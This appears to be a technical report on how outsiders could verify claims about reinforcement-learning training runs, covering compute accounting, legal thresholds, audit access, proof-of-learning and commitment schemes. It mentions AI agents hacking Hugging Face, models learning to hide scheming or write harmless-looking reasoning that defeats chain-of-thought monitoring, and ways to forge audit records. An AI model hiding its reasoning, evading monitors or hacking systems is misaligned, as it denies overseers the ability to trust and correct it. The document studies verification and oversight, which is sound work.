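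A treaty partner is in a weaker position. It would care about total compute and forbidden practices, but it cannot fine a foreign company, and the company's own government may help hide a violation. It also has to consider undeclared runs, which would not appear in the records it was shown. The developer will resist giving a rival state its weights, tasks or methods.

An outside assessor working inside the company can read logs, question staff and ask why a grader changed halfway through a run. This lets the assessor look into claims about ingredients and practices that would be hard to express as a formal proof. However, the assessor is usually there at the company's invitation, and everyone else has to rely on the assessor's report.

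In a run like INTELLECT-2, the roles partly reverse. A coordinator runs the training and pays strangers to generate rollouts, and the strangers make the claims that need checking. The coordinator already has the weights, the tasks and the grader, so secrecy is not an obstacle. It needs to know whether a stranger generated the rollouts with the stated weights or used a smaller, cheaper model and kept the savings.

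### Counting the compute

For each token it processes, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which gives the usual figure of 2 operations for generation. An update takes about 6. The trainer first passes the token through the network again, for 2 operations, then works backwards to find how each weight affected the objective, for about 4 more. For the example run:

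generation: 2 × 32 billion parameters × 32.8 billion tokens ≈ 2.1 × 10²¹

updates: 6 × 32 billion parameters × 32.8 billion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹

The total is 8.4 × 10²¹ operations. It assumes that the developer trains once on every rollout it generates and that grading costs nothing, which is roughly right for a program that compares a number with 77. Other arrangements give very different totals for the same number of weight updates:

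| Arrangement | Operations | Relative to the basic run |
|---|---|---|
| Basic run | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| A reference model of the same size also reads every rollout | 1.05 × 10²² | 1.25 |
| The developer discards three of every four rollouts | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.75 |
| A judge model with 320 billion parameters scores every rollout | 2.9 × 10²² | 3.5 |
| The same judge scores every rollout and the developer discards three of every four | 9.9 × 10²² | 11.7 |

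In the third arrangement, the developer generates 16.4 million rollouts to obtain 4.1 million for training. Generation then takes 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, more than the updates take. In the fourth, the judge reads 32.8 billion tokens at 2 operations per parameter per token. This takes 2.1 × 10²² operations, two and a half times as many as everything else together. A judge that wrote out its reasoning before scoring would need even more.

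None of these totals comes near a legal threshold. That changes with long rollouts. At 1.8 million tokens each, the length at which the basic run matches pre-training on 10 trillion tokens, the two stages together would take 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. With the discarded rollouts and the large judge included, the sum would be 2.4 × 10²⁵. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ lies between those two figures, so whether the model crossed it would depend on the counting rule. (Both figures are too low, because they leave out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of a rollout.)

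A verifier would probably know a run's chip-hours before it knew the number of operations, and converting one into the other adds another uncertainty. Denain and Wu (2026) made this conversion in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to estimate what companies spend on training. They assumed that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%, since generating text keeps the chip less busy. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. On the H800, an Nvidia chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the basic example run would take about 12,000 chip-hours at 20% of peak and 47,000 at 5%. If a verifier knew only that the run took 47,000 chip-hours, the 5% to 20% range would put the total between 8.4 × 10²¹ and 3.4 × 10²² operations. A narrower estimate would require the number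 of tokens or a measurement of how busy the chips were.

A claim's meaning also depends on what counts as "the run". Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models, including post-training, accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A truthful figure for a final run can therefore leave out most of the computing that made it possible, including earlier reinforcement-learning runs in which the developer found out which tasks and graders worked.

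Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid that boundary by having each company log all its workloads. The company would record them in chip-hours, with details such as chip type, model and data, and publish the share that went to making models more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic log, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would not hide the fall in their illustration, but it could hide a lot of reinforcement learning. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and 6% of that is $300 million, while the example run costs at most about $140,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

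### Legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The Act's recitals count pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward that total. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. New York's legislature used the same figure when it passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Neither the European recital nor the Californian definition specifies whether discarded rollouts or a judge model's computation count toward the total.

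Europe applies a different rule when one company modifies another's model. Under European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025, the modifier generally takes on a provider's duties if its own training used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. The example run used less than 0.5% of the compute needed to pre-train the same model, so a company could apply the whole run to someone else's model and stay far below the threshold. Yet o1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which used a similarly small share of compute, made a large difference to capability.

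*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. All three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A compute threshold determines which developers have such duties, and normally only the developer can count the compute it used.

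Developers have released these counts informally. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) shared in March 2025. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models also stayed below 10²⁶, and warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ on its own could miss highly capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently.

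He also blamed the existing threshold for a gap that had already had consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says that McCandlish's figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. backslashN calls the figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a frontier model might need less hardware than the agreements' designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He added that the danger depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require.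 The unverified total settled little, since the participants had to infer from the word "most" which models it covered.

### Rewards on private reasoning

If a grader penalises bad-looking thoughts in a model's chain of thought, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving as before, which would defeat chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers therefore have a reason to promise that no reward depends on the reasoning, and outsiders who rely on monitoring have a reason to check that promise.

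A developer can break such a promise without knowing it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on the market. If the company had said before finding the error that its reward code never read the models' reasoning, the statement would have been false even if sincere.

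An error on this scale is easy to find, but only if the records contain the exact text that reached the grader, because the reward alone isn't enough to establish what the grader read. Eight per cent of the example run is about 328,000 rollouts, and a verifier who checked 100 rollouts chosen at random would find no affected rollout only about once in 4,000 tries. But if the grader had read the reasoning in only 40 rollouts, even a random 1% sample of the run would include none of them about two times in three.

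The same damage can happen indirectly. Staff might notice alarming reasoning during a run and respond by fine-tuning the model on examples of more agreeable reasoning. The promise would still be literally true, because no grader scored the chain of thought, but repeated rounds of this would train the model to hide its thoughts in much the same way. To detect this, a verifier would need to know what the developer saw and how it responded, which a list of rollouts and rewards doesn't show.

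### Checks by access

One proposal for getting that knowledge is a third-party training-run assessment, in which outside evaluators study how a model changed during post-training as well as how it behaves at the end. Its main purpose is to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A model might show clear signs of scheming halfway through training but learn to hide them by the final checkpoint, the one evaluators usually test.

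The assessment could go to three depths. At the shallowest, evaluators would test intermediate checkpoints without seeing any training data. They could send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or question the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers. At the second depth, they would inspect the fine-tuning data, the tasks, the reward models and the rollouts. To interpret the rollouts, they would also need details such as the group size, the clipping range and the rule for discarding attempts. At the third, a process review would examine what the developer's staff noticed at each point and what they decided to do, such as repairing a grader, going back to an earlier checkpoint or adding new data.

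Deeper access puts more secrets at risk, and some are harder to protect than others. Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so evaluators could study them on the developer's machines with a limit on how much they can copy out. An algorithmic trick may fit in one sentence that an evaluator will remember, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements. Evaluators could also send software that scans the rollouts and receive only the scores, but they would have to trust that the developer ran it on the real data. Assessments could begin with an old run or a short stretch of training between two checkpoints. They can proceed alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

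Anthropic has started on a broader arrangement that would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish without its editorial control.

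The first team, six people from METR, started by mid-October with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company made this arrangement because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, including commercially sensitive information about compute and training. The evaluators would see such material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it also wants evaluators to monitor figures such as how it divides its compute.

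METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, shows what this kind of access can produce. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say when they depended on redacted material, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to rely on METR's judgement of it.

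The assessment concerned the speed of research rather than a particular training run, but it used the kind of evidence that access usually provides. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR likewise worked from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence is useful for exposing confusion, since a false belief about a run is likely to contradict someone's log or recollection. It is less useful against a company that prepares its documents to deceive. Because no one has to recompute any part of the run, an evaluator who reads that it used a certain grader learns only what the company recorded.

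The arrangement also depends on goodwill. After a pilot covering several companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could have left the process silently at any time. Legislation could remove that option. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making auditing and embedded evaluators part of a law on frontier AI. That would help a domestic regulator, which could appoint the evaluators and punish a company that misled them. A foreign government would still have to trust evaluators chosen under another country's law to report on records it could not see.

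## Why is reinforcement learning harder to verify than supervised pre-training?

Someone has to recompute part of a training run to show that the developer's records of it are true. Since 2021, researchers have designed several ways of doing this for supervised training, but all of them rely on properties of pre-training that reinforcement learning lacks.

### How a verifier would check pre-training

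*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposes a way to settle disputes over who trained a model. Someone who steals a model gets its weights but not the history of how they developed. During training, the owner therefore logs a checkpoint every k steps, the training settings, and a list of the examples in each batch. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps on the logged data, and measures the distance between its result and the next checkpoint. Rounding differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts any distance below a threshold. The threshold must exceed the rounding error but stay far below the distance between two complete runs that made different random choices.

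To save effort, the verifier repeats only some of the intervals, starting with those where the weights changed most, because a forged log is likely to contain large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that constructing a convincing log backwards from the final weights would take at least as much computation as training the model.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge a log with less computation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues described the first attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Fang, Jia and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), could not get one of these attacks to work and found that a verifier could block another by comparing checkpoints that were closer together. But they then built forgeries that took less computation and worked across different settings. They traced the weakness partly to the tolerance for rounding,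 which leaves room for false steps, and partly to checking only some intervals, which a forger can exploit. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version of the scheme that resists forgery among the unsolved problems.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for governments. Their case is harder, because the developer did train the model and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to disguise how. In his scheme, software built into each AI chip copies the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and records a hash of them. The developer keeps a training transcript of the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, collect the hashes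 and ask for the transcript of the training run that produced those weights. Both sides then replay parts of the transcript on a cluster they both trust, so the verifier never has to see the raw data.

A verifier needs many more inspections to catch smaller runs. Shavit calculated that for a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, assuming each chip records its weights about once every ten days. By the same formula, catching a run the size of the example, 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, would require about 910,000 inspections a year, or about nine per chip.

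Shavit also suggested that the developer commit to its settings and batches at the start. The developer then could not design a false transcript that ended at the recorded weights, because it would not yet know those weights. He added that it was "not obvious" how to extend this to online reinforcement learning, where nobody can know the training data in advance.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) makes early commitment more precise. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes the results together with a short random number to get a seed. A public procedure uses the seed to generate the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document changes the seed and therefore the whole order. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, the developer almost certainly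 trained on the declared dataset.

To test the fit, the verifier uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read:

memorisation of a passage = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

Memorisation is the loss on unseen text minus the loss on the passage, so losses of 3.20 and 3.15 give a memorisation of 0.05. Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and found that memorisation of each segment of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. The pattern was missing from fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones, and it weakened when they skipped some of the declared data. Testing 1% of the text added 1.3% to the cost of the run. However, the method can miss small amounts of undeclared extra data, and Choi and colleagues state that it does not apply to reinforcement learning.

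In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that would keep the data, weights and architecture secret from the auditor. After the developer commits to all three, the auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one complete training step on them as specified. At every later step, the developer publishes hashes of six intermediate results from each layer of the network, linked in a chain so that the developer can't replace an earlier hash. Devices on the cables between machines separately hash the traffic. The auditor can then choose any step and random entries in its results, and the developer reruns the step and proves that those entries follow from the committed weights and data. If 1% of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 4,605 would miss them all with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ (about 10⁻²⁰).

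Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these measures would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to add numbers in a fixed order. The design is still only a proposal, and they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Even within pre-training, the design covers only dense models, in which every weight helps to process every token. The researchers list reinforcement learning as number 11 of 13 open problems.

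### Where the assumptions fail

These schemes depend on six assumptions, though no scheme needs all six. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of better and worse answers, satisfies the assumptions in much the same way as pre-training.

| Assumption | Pre-training | DPO on stored pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data exist before training | Yes | Yes | Only the prompts do |
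| The order of the data is fixed | Yes | Yes | It can depend on rewards and timing |
| One program does all the work | Nearly | Nearly | No, at least three do |
| The loss is a known formula | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it needs rewards from elsewhere |
| Nothing outside the cluster matters | Yes | Yes, once the pairs exist | Not if people, tools or outside models take part |
| Training looks unlike inference | Yes | Yes | Only on the trainer's machines |

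Pre-training data exist before training starts, but reinforcement-learning rollouts are generated during the run, so the developer could commit to each step's rollouts only just before training on them. Choi and colleagues describe a similar procedure for datasets that arrive one after another, with a new seed for each. But their method requires the developer to choose the data before it knows the weights, so that it can't design text to push the weights in a particular direction. In reinforcement learning, the developer already has the current weights when it records the rollouts, so the verifier also needs evidence that the policy generated those rollouts.

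The starting weights cause a related problem. Shavit wanted every run to begin from verifiably random weights, so that a developer couldn't present the end of one run as the beginning of another. Reinforcement learning has to begin from a trained model, so the verifier must either check that model's history too or accept it as given. (The same is true of DPO and any other fine-tuning.)

The memorisation test also works poorly. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so training makes some of the group's rollouts more likely and others less likely. These effects tend to cancel if the verifier averages over the group. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a company trained on its users' documents, reports that reinforcement learning may change a model's answers only subtly, which makes tests based on memorisation ineffective. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement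 Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that in rule-based reinforcement learning, prompts the starting model already handles well often cause only weak updates. A verifier might therefore find no trace of a prompt that the developer used.

In supervised pre-training, the developer can fix the order of the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a seed could determine the order in which prompts are drawn, but not which of them reach the trainer. INTELLECT-2 discarded groups of rollouts that all had the same reward, so the contents of a batch depended on the rewards. Timing also matters if the trainer takes rollouts as they finish, because a slow machine can push a rollout into a later batch. The developer can record the order afterwards, but by then it could have chosen which rollouts to keep. A verifier would need the discarded rollouts to see how it chose.

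**Reinforcement learning uses a generator as well as a trainer.** Jia and colleagues left inference out of their scheme because it generally takes much less computation than training and other methods already existed for checking it. But in reinforcement learning, the inference that generates rollouts is part of training. It accounts for a quarter of the operations in the example run, or 57% if the developer discards three of every four rollouts. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) treats matching the speeds of the generator and trainer as a separate engineering problem. The generator and trainer can also give slightly different probabilities to the same token.

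Software agents add another program to the training process. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a system that connects a coding agent to separate software for generation and training. An agent program may store its history as text, and converting that text back into tokens does not always recover the tokens the policy generated. For example, if the policy generated "unable" as "un" and "able", the trainer might receive it as a single token and adjust the probability of a token the policy never generated. The system detects such differences and trains only on passages it can match to the policy's actual output. A verifier would also have to check the matching program, because it determines which tokens are used for training.

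The pre-training loss is a known formula, −log p, which anyone with the text and the weights can compute. Reinforcement learning formulas are also public, but they have more settings. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a GRPO run with four attempts per problem, a coefficient of 0.04 on the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a clipping range from 0.8 to 1.28. The run also deducted 0.05 for a partially valid proof step and 0.1 for an erroneous one. A developer could commit to all these numbers in advance.

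But the formula works equally well with false rewards. Suppose that the grader gave four rollouts rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, but the developer recorded and trained on 0, 1, 1 and 0. The advantages would change from +1, −1, −1 and +1 to −1, +1, +1 and −1, and the trainer would push the policy towards the wrong answers. A verifier who replayed the update from the recorded rewards would still get a perfect match.

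The verifier would also lose a simple check available in pre-training, which is to look for odd jumps in the loss on unseen text. Choi and colleagues took this check from earlier work on proof-of-learning. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the average reward, which the developer's own grader produces.

Reinforcement learning is harder to verify by replay when training depends on replies from outside the cluster. The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assumes that the inputs to each training step fully determine the traffic between machines, so that the developer can reproduce it later. But when an agent searches the web or runs a program, the weights don't determine the reply. By the time of the replay, the web page may have changed, or another company may have withdrawn the model that judged the answers. A person asked to compare the same two answers again may choose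 differently. The verifier can check that the trainer used the recorded reply, but replay alone can't show that the reply was genuine.

**Training looks different from inference.** Some proposals would detect training from physical measurements, without examining the data or the weights. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) rely on the fact that large training runs pause heavy computation about once a second while the chips exchange results. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

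Experiments on real chips gave similar results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest workloads. Recordings in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) show that a single weight update can remain visible when surrounded by inference.

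None of these three studies lists reinforcement learning among the kinds of training it tested. In a reinforcement-learning run, the machines that generate rollouts are doing inference, and a detector would correctly label them as such. A detector might still find the trainer's machines, because they compute updates, but the verifier would not know how much of the inference elsewhere belonged to the same run. A verifier that counted only the operations that looked like training would miss generation, which makes up a quarter of the example run's total.

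*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Limits on communication between servers face the same difficulty because, as the essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out, much of reinforcement learning is inference and needs little communication.

### What is easier to check

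A reinforcement-learning run produces relatively little text. At four bytes per token, the 32.8 billion tokens of the example run take up 131 gigabytes, about as much as two copies of the policy's weights. A pre-training dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take up 40 terabytes. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) describes a small real run that trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,733 samples of mathematical proofs. The batch size was 16, with 10 rollouts per problem and at most 14,000 tokens per rollout. The text of one step therefore took up at most about 9 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights at two bytes per parameter.

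The weights are therefore the main storage problem. Saving them after each of the example run's 1,000 steps would take 64 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider 81 terabytes modest for a frontier cluster, but that is only enough to store the weights from 100 steps of a model with 405 billion parameters. Text also takes a lot of storage when rollouts are very long. At 1.8 million tokens per rollout, the example run would produce about 29 terabytes of text.

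Checking a rollout is also much faster than generating it. The generator has to produce 8,000 tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. A model checking the finished text can process all 8,000 positions at once and give the probability of every recorded token. Language models process a user's prompt the same way, in a phase that Kimpson and colleagues describe as brief and limited by computing speed.

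Processing a rollout's tokens in parallel takes about as many operations as generating them one at a time, but the chip reads the weights from memory once for the whole text instead of once for each new token. Checking a random 1% of the example run's rollouts would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 20 chip-hours on an H800 running at 30% of its peak speed. The verifier would need the version of the weights that generated each rollout, and would have to allow for random sampling and rounding when interpreting the probabilities.

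Rule-based graders take little compute to rerun. Comparing a final answer with 77 takes almost no time. Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, needs more. The Lean run described above allowed 15 seconds for each proof and counted anything slower as a failure. At that limit, regrading all 4.1 million rollouts of the example run would take at most about 17,000 hours on one ordinary processor, and a 1% sample about 170 hours. The time limit could cause a few mismatches even without cheating, because a proof that ran out of time on a busy machine might finish on the verifier's.

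### DPO as the boundary case

DPO shows how much easier verification becomes when the model does not write its own training data. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) ] )

Here π(a) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer, π_ref(a) is the same for the reference model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to the reference. If the two models are identical at the start, the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the expression becomes 5 and, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47.

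A verifier can compute this loss from the stored pairs and the two models. The developer can commit to the pairs, their order and the reference model before training, and then prove or replay sampled steps as in pre-training. A memorisation test could also work in a modified form, because each stored pair records which answer training should have made more likely relative to the other.

Verifying the training would not show where the pairs came from. A developer might claim that people chose the better answers when an AI model did, just as it might misdescribe the source of a pre-training dataset. Some developers also repeat DPO in rounds, using the updated model to write new answers for the next set of pairs. The verifier then has to check generated text as well, but five rounds would produce only five batches of answers, each from one fixed checkpoint, whereas the example run produces 1,000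 batches from a policy that keeps changing.

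## What could a developer commit to, and how would a verifier sample it?

Because the rollouts do not exist before the run, a reinforcement-learning developer has to keep making commitments as the run goes on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch what their pre-training design would need for this in open problem 11, which has five parts:

1. The developer commits to the random seed behind every rollout and to the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the policy picks unlikely tokens.
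2. The proof checks that the committed policy, run with the committed seed, produces exactly the stored rollout.
3. The developer commits to the reference model, which the record of pre-training usually covers already.
4. The developer commits to the grader. A rule-based grader goes into the run's specification. A reward model has a training run of its own, which needs a separate commitment.
5. For each sampled token, the proof checks whether clipping removed it from the update.

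Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with rule-based reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, because it has no reward model whose history must be checked. They give five requirements but no protocol for meeting them.

### A commitment schedule

A full schedule needs more entries than open problem 11 lists. In the last column below, "base design" marks entries the pre-training design already covers, and "neither" marks additions.

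| When | What the developer commits to | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Starting weights | Base design |
| | Reference model | Open problem 11 |
| | Grader: its code, or its weights and training record | Open problem 11 |
| | Task set | Base design, as the dataset |
| | Environment images (frozen copies of the files and programs an agent works with) | Neither |
| | Sampling settings and clipping range | Open problem 11 |
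| | Learning rate and other optimiser settings | Base design |
| | Group size and the rule for discarding rollouts | Neither |
| | Rule that derives the random seeds | Neither; open problem 11 commits to the seeds themselves |
| At each step | Policy version behind each rollout | Neither |
| | Prompt identifiers | Base design, as the batch |
| | Tokens of each rollout | Open problem 11 |
| | Probability the generator gave each token | Neither, though the clipping check needs it |
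| | Rewards | Open problem 11, through the grader |
| | Which rollouts the developer discarded | Neither |
| | Resulting weights and optimiser state | Base design |

Most of the additions reflect how real runs work. In a run like INTELLECT-2, the rollouts in a batch come from a policy several updates old, so the record has to name the policy version, not just "the committed policy" that open problem 11 refers to. Otherwise, the developer could wait for a challenge and then pick whichever version best fitted a doubtful rollout. When the generator receives new weights in the middle of a long rollout, the record also has to give the token at which the version changed.

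*ReplayAudit*, the auditing system for outsourced fine-tuning, tests what happens when the record leaves out one item at a time. A provider could swap the base model undetected if the record lacked the hash of the specification, train on other data if it lacked the hashes of the batches, and forge the last stretch of the run if it lacked the hash of the checkpoint.

For one step of the example run, the commitments could follow this order:

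1. The developer publishes the hash of the current weights.
2. A public source of randomness produces a new value, which determines the seeds for the rollouts.
3. The generator writes the rollouts, and the developer publishes a Merkle root covering all of them.
4. The grader scores them, and the developer publishes a root for the rewards and the list of discarded rollouts.
5. The trainer computes the update, and the developer publishes the hash of the new weights and optimiser state.

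If the developer commits to the rollouts before grading, it can't edit an answer after seeing its score. This matters most when the grader is a person or an AI model. If generation overlaps with training, the second and third stages would refer to an older version of the weights than the fifth.

### Freezing the record first

If a developer knew that the verifier would check steps 12, 407 and 880, it could run those three honestly and falsify the rest. The verifier must therefore choose its samples after the developer can no longer change the record. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier picks a secret number before training and publishes a commitment to it. When training ends, the verifier signs the last entry in the developer's chain of hashes, which fixes the whole record. It then reveals its number, and a public formula turns the number into a list of steps, layers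 and values to check. The verifier's commitment also protects the developer, because without it the verifier could study the record and then choose the samples most likely to expose trade secrets.

This arrangement relies on the verifier to keep the number secret. A bribed inspector could pass it to the developer, and the other parties to a treaty would have no way of knowing. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) instead uses a randomness beacon called drand, a network whose members jointly publish a new random value every three seconds. The data holder sends a list of salted hashes to several independent servers, which sign receipts stating when it arrived. The beacon's value two rounds after the commitment determines the sample. Nobody can predict that value unless enough of the beacon's members collude, and the recorded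 arrival time can be trusted if at least one of the required servers is honest. The list takes 67 bytes per item, or about 274 kilobytes for the 4,096 rollouts in one step of the example run.

A simpler option is to compute the sampling seed from the commitments. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking AI models run on a network of strangers' machines, hashes together the commitments of all the participants. This is weaker when one developer posts every commitment, because the developer could change a salt, recompute the root, see which samples would result and repeat until the sample missed everything it had falsified. If each sample had a 99% chance of catching the fraud, this would take about 100 tries on average, each needing only some hashing.

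Karamuk and colleagues address a related loophole that the beacon leaves open. A data holder could register several versions of the same data, differing only in their salts, and present the one whose sample reveals the fewest bad items. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and a tenth of the items are revealed, a single attempt escapes detection 35% of the time, and at least one of five attempts escapes 88% of the time. To close the loophole, the parties agree on a name for each commitment in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment per name. For a training run, the name could consist of the run's name and the step number. The verifier also has to ask the servers directly what they registered, because a developer that disliked its sample might claim that the registration had failed and try again under a new name.

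Under both designs, a developer fails the audit if it does not produce a sampled item. If the verifier picked a replacement instead, the developer could hide any rollout by claiming to have lost it.

### Seeds the developer cannot choose

The seeds for the rollouts need the same protection. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 shows some behaviour that the developer has promised not to encourage. In an honest run, about 1.6% of groups of 16 would contain an example of it. A developer free to choose its seeds could try about 1,000 of them for each place in a group and record only the ones that produced the behaviour. Every recorded rollout would pass a replay, because the policy generated it from the stated seed. The record would also leave out the computation spent on the discarded attempts.

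To prevent this, the developer can derive each seed from a value that appears only after it has committed to the weights:

seed = H(beacon value ‖ policy version ‖ prompt identifier ‖ rollout number)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the items end to end. The same beacon value can determine which prompts the system draws. Using a new value for each version of the weights also keeps the developer from knowing all the seeds from the start. If it knew them, it could try tiny changes to the weights, small enough to pass as rounding error, until the next rollouts came out as it wished. The wait for each new value is short compared with the 14 minutes INTELLECT-2 needed to send out new weights.

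The rule also makes gaps visible. Each prompt in the example run should have rollouts numbered 1 to 16, and the developer would have to account for any missing number. (It would not expose rollouts from a separate run that the developer never declared.)

In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) used a similar rule in a live run. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters for 158 steps on 15.75 billion tokens, which strangers generated for payment. For each checkpoint, the coordinator drew a secret, immediately published a commitment to it, and revealed it once the checkpoint was more than 16 versions old. The secret, the task environment, the prompt, the checkpoint, the rollout number and the position in the text together determined the randomness behind each token. A stranger who disliked a result could not draw again, but could abandon the whole group of 16 and lose the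 payment. Fanucci and El Hassani acknowledge that this leaves some room for selection.

Their scheme assumes an honest coordinator. In an audit of a developer, the developer would be the coordinator, so the coordinator's secret would offer no protection and a beacon would have to replace it.

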